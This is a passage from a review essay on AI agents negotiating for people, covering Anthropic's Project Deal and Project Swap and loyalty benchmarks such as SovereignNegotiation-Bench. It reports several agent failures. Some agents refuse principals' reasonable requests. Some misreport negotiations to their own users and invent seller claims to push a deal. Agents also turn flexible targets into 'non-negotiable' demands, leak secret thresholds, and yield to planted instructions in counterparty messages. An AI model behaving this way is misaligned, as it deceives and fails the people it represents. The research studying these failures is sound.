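In both retraining experiments, a small amount of extra training, 2,000 short answers or 400 worked games, changed how the model behaved under the same prompts. The original leaning therefore can't have come only from the prompts' wording. It belongs to the trained model, though it is easily shifted. The steering experiments of Cook and colleagues support this conclusion, since they changed offers by adjusting a model's activations without retraining it.

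These results don't show which stage of the original training produced the leaning. Yadav and colleagues suspect post-training, but a preference picked up in pretraining might be just as easy to shift afterwards. The near-zero cooperation of o3-mini and o4-mini shows that an assistant needn't be cooperative in these games, but those models differ from GPT-4o in too many ways to identify the cause. Identifying the stage would require running the same games on one model before and after its post-training, with an answer format simple enough for the earlier version to follow.

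## Negotiating for real people

The tendencies described so far appeared in games with invented payoffs. When a person sends an agent to sell her bicycle, she already has preferences, and the agent knows only what she has told it. Several recent experiments imitate this situation, and in one of them people honoured the deals their agents made.

### A week of trading at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for second-hand goods among the company's staff. In December 2025, 69 employees in San Francisco volunteered and received $100 each to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The researchers turned the answers into a prompt for each person's agent.

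The agents traded in a Slack channel, where they posted items, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language. The employees couldn't step in once trading began. The researchers ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant's agent had an even chance of running on Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. The agents struck 186 deals there, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met and exchanged the goods.

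Opus, the stronger model, got better terms than Haiku. The same people took part in both mixed markets, so their results under the two models can be compared. Opus closed about two more deals per person. One person's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and for $65 when Opus did.

Some participants had asked for hard bargaining. One told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". The researchers had Claude mark the interviews that contained such instructions, then estimated the effect of those instructions.

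| Outcome | Effect of Opus instead of Haiku | Effect of aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 points (p = 0.057) | +5.2 points (p = 0.43) |
| Price a seller receives | +$2.68 (p = 0.030) | +$0.95 (p = 0.275) |
| Price a buyer pays | −$2.45 (p = 0.015) | +$0.56 (p = 0.778) |

The average item sold for $20.05, so an advantage of about $2.50 is substantial. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effects. Aggressive sellers earned about $6 more per item before any adjustment, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher, which explains almost all of the gap.

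### Why asking for toughness made no clear difference

There may be too little data to detect an effect of prompting. The p-values in the last column imply wide 95% intervals. For buyers, the interval runs from paying about $3.30 less per item to paying about $4.50 more, so it includes the $2.45 that an Opus buyer saved. The interval for sellers' prices reaches about $2.70, which is what an Opus seller gained. Given these intervals, prompting could have mattered as much as model quality, although Anthropic concludes that it mattered much less.

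The comparison between models is also more reliable than the comparison between instructions. Models were assigned at random in the mixed markets, but participants chose their own instructions, and those who asked for lowballing may own different things from those who didn't. The participants were all volunteers from one AI company trading with coworkers, and the researchers hadn't tried to make the market especially competitive.

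A request for toughness also concerns only manner, so it doesn't change the owner's lowest price. The higher asking prices, which were part of the goal, do seem to have affected what sellers received, although aggressive sellers may just have owned more valuable things.

A participant called Rowan gave his agent a style that had no effect on the outcome. He wanted it to talk like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and it did so throughout the bargaining over the folding bicycle. The seller suggested $75, Rowan's agent offered $55, and they settled halfway, on $65. His agent had also told the whole market that it had up to $100 to spend, which no hard bargainer would do.

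Anthropic cites the cowboy as evidence that the agents followed instructions well. That is fair for style, but a cowboy accent doesn't make anyone's deal worse. A model that leans toward agreeable deals might adopt the accent and still go easy on a coworker when told to bargain hard. If so, the null result would be close to leakage.

The final prices fit two explanations, and opening offers would help to decide between them. If agents with aggressive instructions opened no lower than the others, the instruction didn't change their behaviour. If they opened lower and still paid the same, they followed the instruction, but the tactic didn't work. Anthropic also notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) did find that prompting strategies affect how agents perform.

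A follow-up makes limited data less likely to be the whole explanation. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and their agents traded the books. The researchers then reran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. However, models differ in skill as well as disposition, so this doesn't show that the agents resisted their instructions.

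### Nineteen ping-pong balls

One agent in the December market chose something to buy that nobody had assigned. An employee named Mikaela told her agent that it could buy one thing under $5 as a gift to itself. The agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. This happened in the real market, so the seller brought the balls in, and the office now keeps them on Claude's behalf.

Mikaela gave permission and set the price limit, but the model picked the item, so the purchase is evidence of an intrinsic preference. It is only one observation, however. The seller's agent had advertised the ping-pong balls as "perfectly spherical orbs of possibility", and the buyer repeated the phrase when it explained its choice. The buyer may have been responding to a good advertisement, or playing the part of a whimsical AI that has been offered a present. To find out whether Claude likes ping-pong balls, a researcher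 would have to offer the gift many times, with the listings reordered and rewritten in plain words.

### Wishes without a payoff table

In a market like this one, unlike in a laboratory experiment with assigned scores, a bad deal costs someone money or leaves them with an object they don't want. People also state their wishes in ordinary words, which can cover things that payoff tables don't list.

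A participant called Mark told his agent that he wanted his coworkers to think of him as nice, and added "I want to facilitate trade". If his agent sells a lamp for $5 below the asking price, it may be doing just what he wanted, though in a laboratory negotiation the same concession would count as lost points. Another agent judged its owner's taste very well but bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had, because he hadn't thought to mention that he owned it.

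The drawback of this realism is that nobody knows what each deal was worth to Mark. Participants named minimum and asking prices, so the assignment is more definite than a bare role description. But those prices don't measure how much money he would give up to seem generous, which a researcher would need to know to measure leakage.

Participants' satisfaction is a poor substitute. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results under Opus and 11 under Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. Either people didn't notice they had received worse prices, or a few dollars mattered less to them than what they had bought.

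*Project Swap* provides part of the missing measure of people's own preferences. Participants ranked ten books by how much they wanted to read them, and the researchers compared this ranking with their agent's. After a five-minute chat, the two rankings put 61% of pairs of books in the same order, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because of what the agents didn't know about their participants, rather than how they traded.

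An agent can therefore bargain faithfully for a person but pursue the wrong book. When an interview doesn't fully reveal a person's preferences, the model may fill the gap with its own. To test this, researchers could ask the same model to rank the ten books with no reader in mind. If its mistakes about people consistently lean toward that ranking, its own preferences are a likely cause, though it might also be guessing what most readers like.

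### Loyal agents and agents that refuse too much

Benchmarks of loyalty replace the real person with an invented one whose limits the researcher knows. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) has 75 test cases in which an agent takes instructions from a principal in one conversation and deals with a counterparty in another. The counterparty asks for secrets, flatters and invents deadlines. An agent fails if it gives way under pressure, hints that its principal is desperate, or reveals private facts in conversation or in a document it drafts. It also fails if it refuses the principal's reasonable requests, so an agent can't score well by refusing everything.

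In one example, the agent sells a used car. Asked for the lowest acceptable price, it answers $12,000, which the seller had told it to keep secret. When the buyer threatens to leave, the agent accepts $11,500 and remarks that the seller is "pretty motivated". The seller's instructions are inconsistent. They set a minimum of $12,000 but also tell the agent to walk away below $11,500, so accepting $11,500 violates the first instruction but not the second. Real people also write inconsistent instructions.

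Li and Shi tested 13 models on 36 of the cases, with and without added rules about loyalty. Nine models failed in fewer than 20% of conversations, and three failed in 54 to 75%. These three made an unjustified refusal in 67% of their conversations, compared with 14% for the better group, and disclosed a secret in 3%, compared with 12%.

The researchers attribute disloyalty to sycophancy toward whoever is speaking. This explanation fits the car sale well, but it can't explain the worst results, because an agreeable model would have done what its principal asked. The tally covers only refusals and disclosures, so it doesn't show how often agents conceded on price.

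A learned caution about sharing information explains the refusals better. They were already common without any rules about loyalty, and they varied between releases from the same company, with Qwen3-32B in the better group but not Qwen3.5-27B. Li and Shi take this as a sign that post-training is responsible. Such caution would be a kind of competing preference, although it concerns what the agent discloses rather than which deal it prefers.

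A model that loses track of which conversation it is in might still treat its own principal as an outsider. To check for this, a researcher could repeat the principal's request with no counterparty present. Any refusals that remain can't come from confusing the principal with the counterparty.

### Keeping to a threshold and keeping it secret

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) avoids the need for a judge by having programs play both the principal and the counterparty. Its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, pairs each of 252 situations, such as refund disputes, medical bills and private sales, with each of seven counterparty tactics, for a total of 1,764 scenarios. The principal sets a threshold and a band of offers just above it that the agent may accept only after asking. If the agent reveals the threshold, the counterparty offers exactly that much and stops conceding.

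Liu takes five duties from the law on people who act for others. A run counts as a "faithful success" if the agent reaches the right outcome without accepting less than the threshold (loyalty), exceeding its authority, or revealing what the principal wants kept private. Liu reports the other two duties, candor and diligence, separately. He measures candor by how often an agent asks the principal to approve an amount that the counterparty never offered.

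Seventeen open models achieved faithful success in 6 to 75% of runs, compared with 92% for a simple program that follows careful rules. Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48% breached at least one of the three duties. Candor was less of a problem, with sixteen models misstating an offer to the principal in at most 7% of runs. The exception, gpt-oss-20b, did so in 27% of runs and also had far more trouble than the others replying in the required format.

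Apart from two very small Qwen models, the agents accepted less than the threshold in only 1 to 6% of runs. But one model told the counterparty its threshold in 80% of runs, and several others did so in about half. A model that wanted the other side to do well would accept poor terms, so one that reveals its threshold but refuses to go below it has more likely misjudged what the information is worth, or thinks it ought to be open.

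Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the best of the models, failed in one case through poor judgement rather than generosity. The agent asked an internet provider for a credit of $165, then warned that its client would complain to the authorities unless they agreed "at or above $145". It meant this as a threat, but it also revealed the threshold, so the provider offered exactly $145.

The effects of the counterparty's tactics give little support to agreeableness as an explanation for the models' failures. When the counterparty invented a deadline or cited a made-up policy, breaches rose by at most one percentage point compared with a cooperative counterparty. They rose by 16 points when its message contained a planted instruction, such as a fake compliance check that demanded a passport number. The models seem to be less vulnerable to pressure than to text that looks like an order. But they achieved faithful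 success in only 38% of runs even with a cooperative counterparty, so a general tendency to please may have caused failures even without pressure.

Larger models within a family were not reliably more faithful, which suggests that the rest is not simply due to lack of skill. On the one model where Liu tried remedies, a checklist of duties made no significant difference. Li and Shi's loyalty rules lowered faithful success by 7 points because the agent made far fewer deals. All of these models answered with little or no reasoning beforehand, and none was a leading commercial system, so the figures may understate what current agents can do.

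### When the principal stays in the conversation

These benchmarks fix the principal's wishes in advance. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, kept the payoffs the same and changed how the agent learned about them. In one condition, the agent read its principal's preferences in the prompt. In the other, it had to ask a simulated user (GPT-5.6 Terra), who also had to approve the final deal. Eight models played seven games, for a total of 11,200 runs.

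Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average than agents without one. The increase was largest in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, at 36% in haggling over a price and 26% in splitting $100. In two games where both sides can profit by trading items they value differently, earnings didn't change significantly. The users evidently made agents hold out for more but didn't help them find better trades.

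GPT-5.6 Terra also earned 9.6% more as an agent when another copy of itself played the user, a gain that can't be explained by a stronger model coaching a weaker one. It was able to bargain harder but did so only when somebody spoke up for the principal, which counts against incompetence as an explanation for its softness without a user. That softness could instead come from a leaning toward agreement or from giving too little weight to preferences it had read only once.

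What the user said mattered more than whether a user was present. When the user replied to everything with a line such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain disappeared. A user who took part only at the beginning produced a gain of 7.0%. The disappearance of the gain fits the idea that a model defers to whoever is speaking, because a user who asks for nothing gives the model no request to follow.

The agents also became less honest on their users' behalf. They presented a flexible wish as a fixed demand in 17% of runs with a user, up from 3% without one. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". This looks like excessive zeal for the user, against the user's explicit instructions, and can't be explained by a wish to please the counterparty.

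Agents misled their own users in 14.3% of runs, mostly by misreporting the negotiation. The rate was 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Even with the user who left everything to the agent, the rate averaged 8.6%. Pan and colleagues found that this behaviour was essentially unrelated to an agent's payout, and they regard it as a failure rather than a tactic.

Some of these cases suggest a preference for closing the deal. One agent urged its user to accept by claiming that the seller wouldn't lower the price, which the seller had never said. Other cases look like confusion, such as when an agent told its user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the standing offer instead, and then blamed "the system". Inaccurate statements to the counterparty also roughly doubled when there was a user, as one would expect if agents have trouble keeping track of two conversations. The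 direction of the errors could separate the two explanations. An agent that wants to close should make offers sound better than they are and alternatives worse, while a confused agent's errors should favour holding out about as often as accepting.
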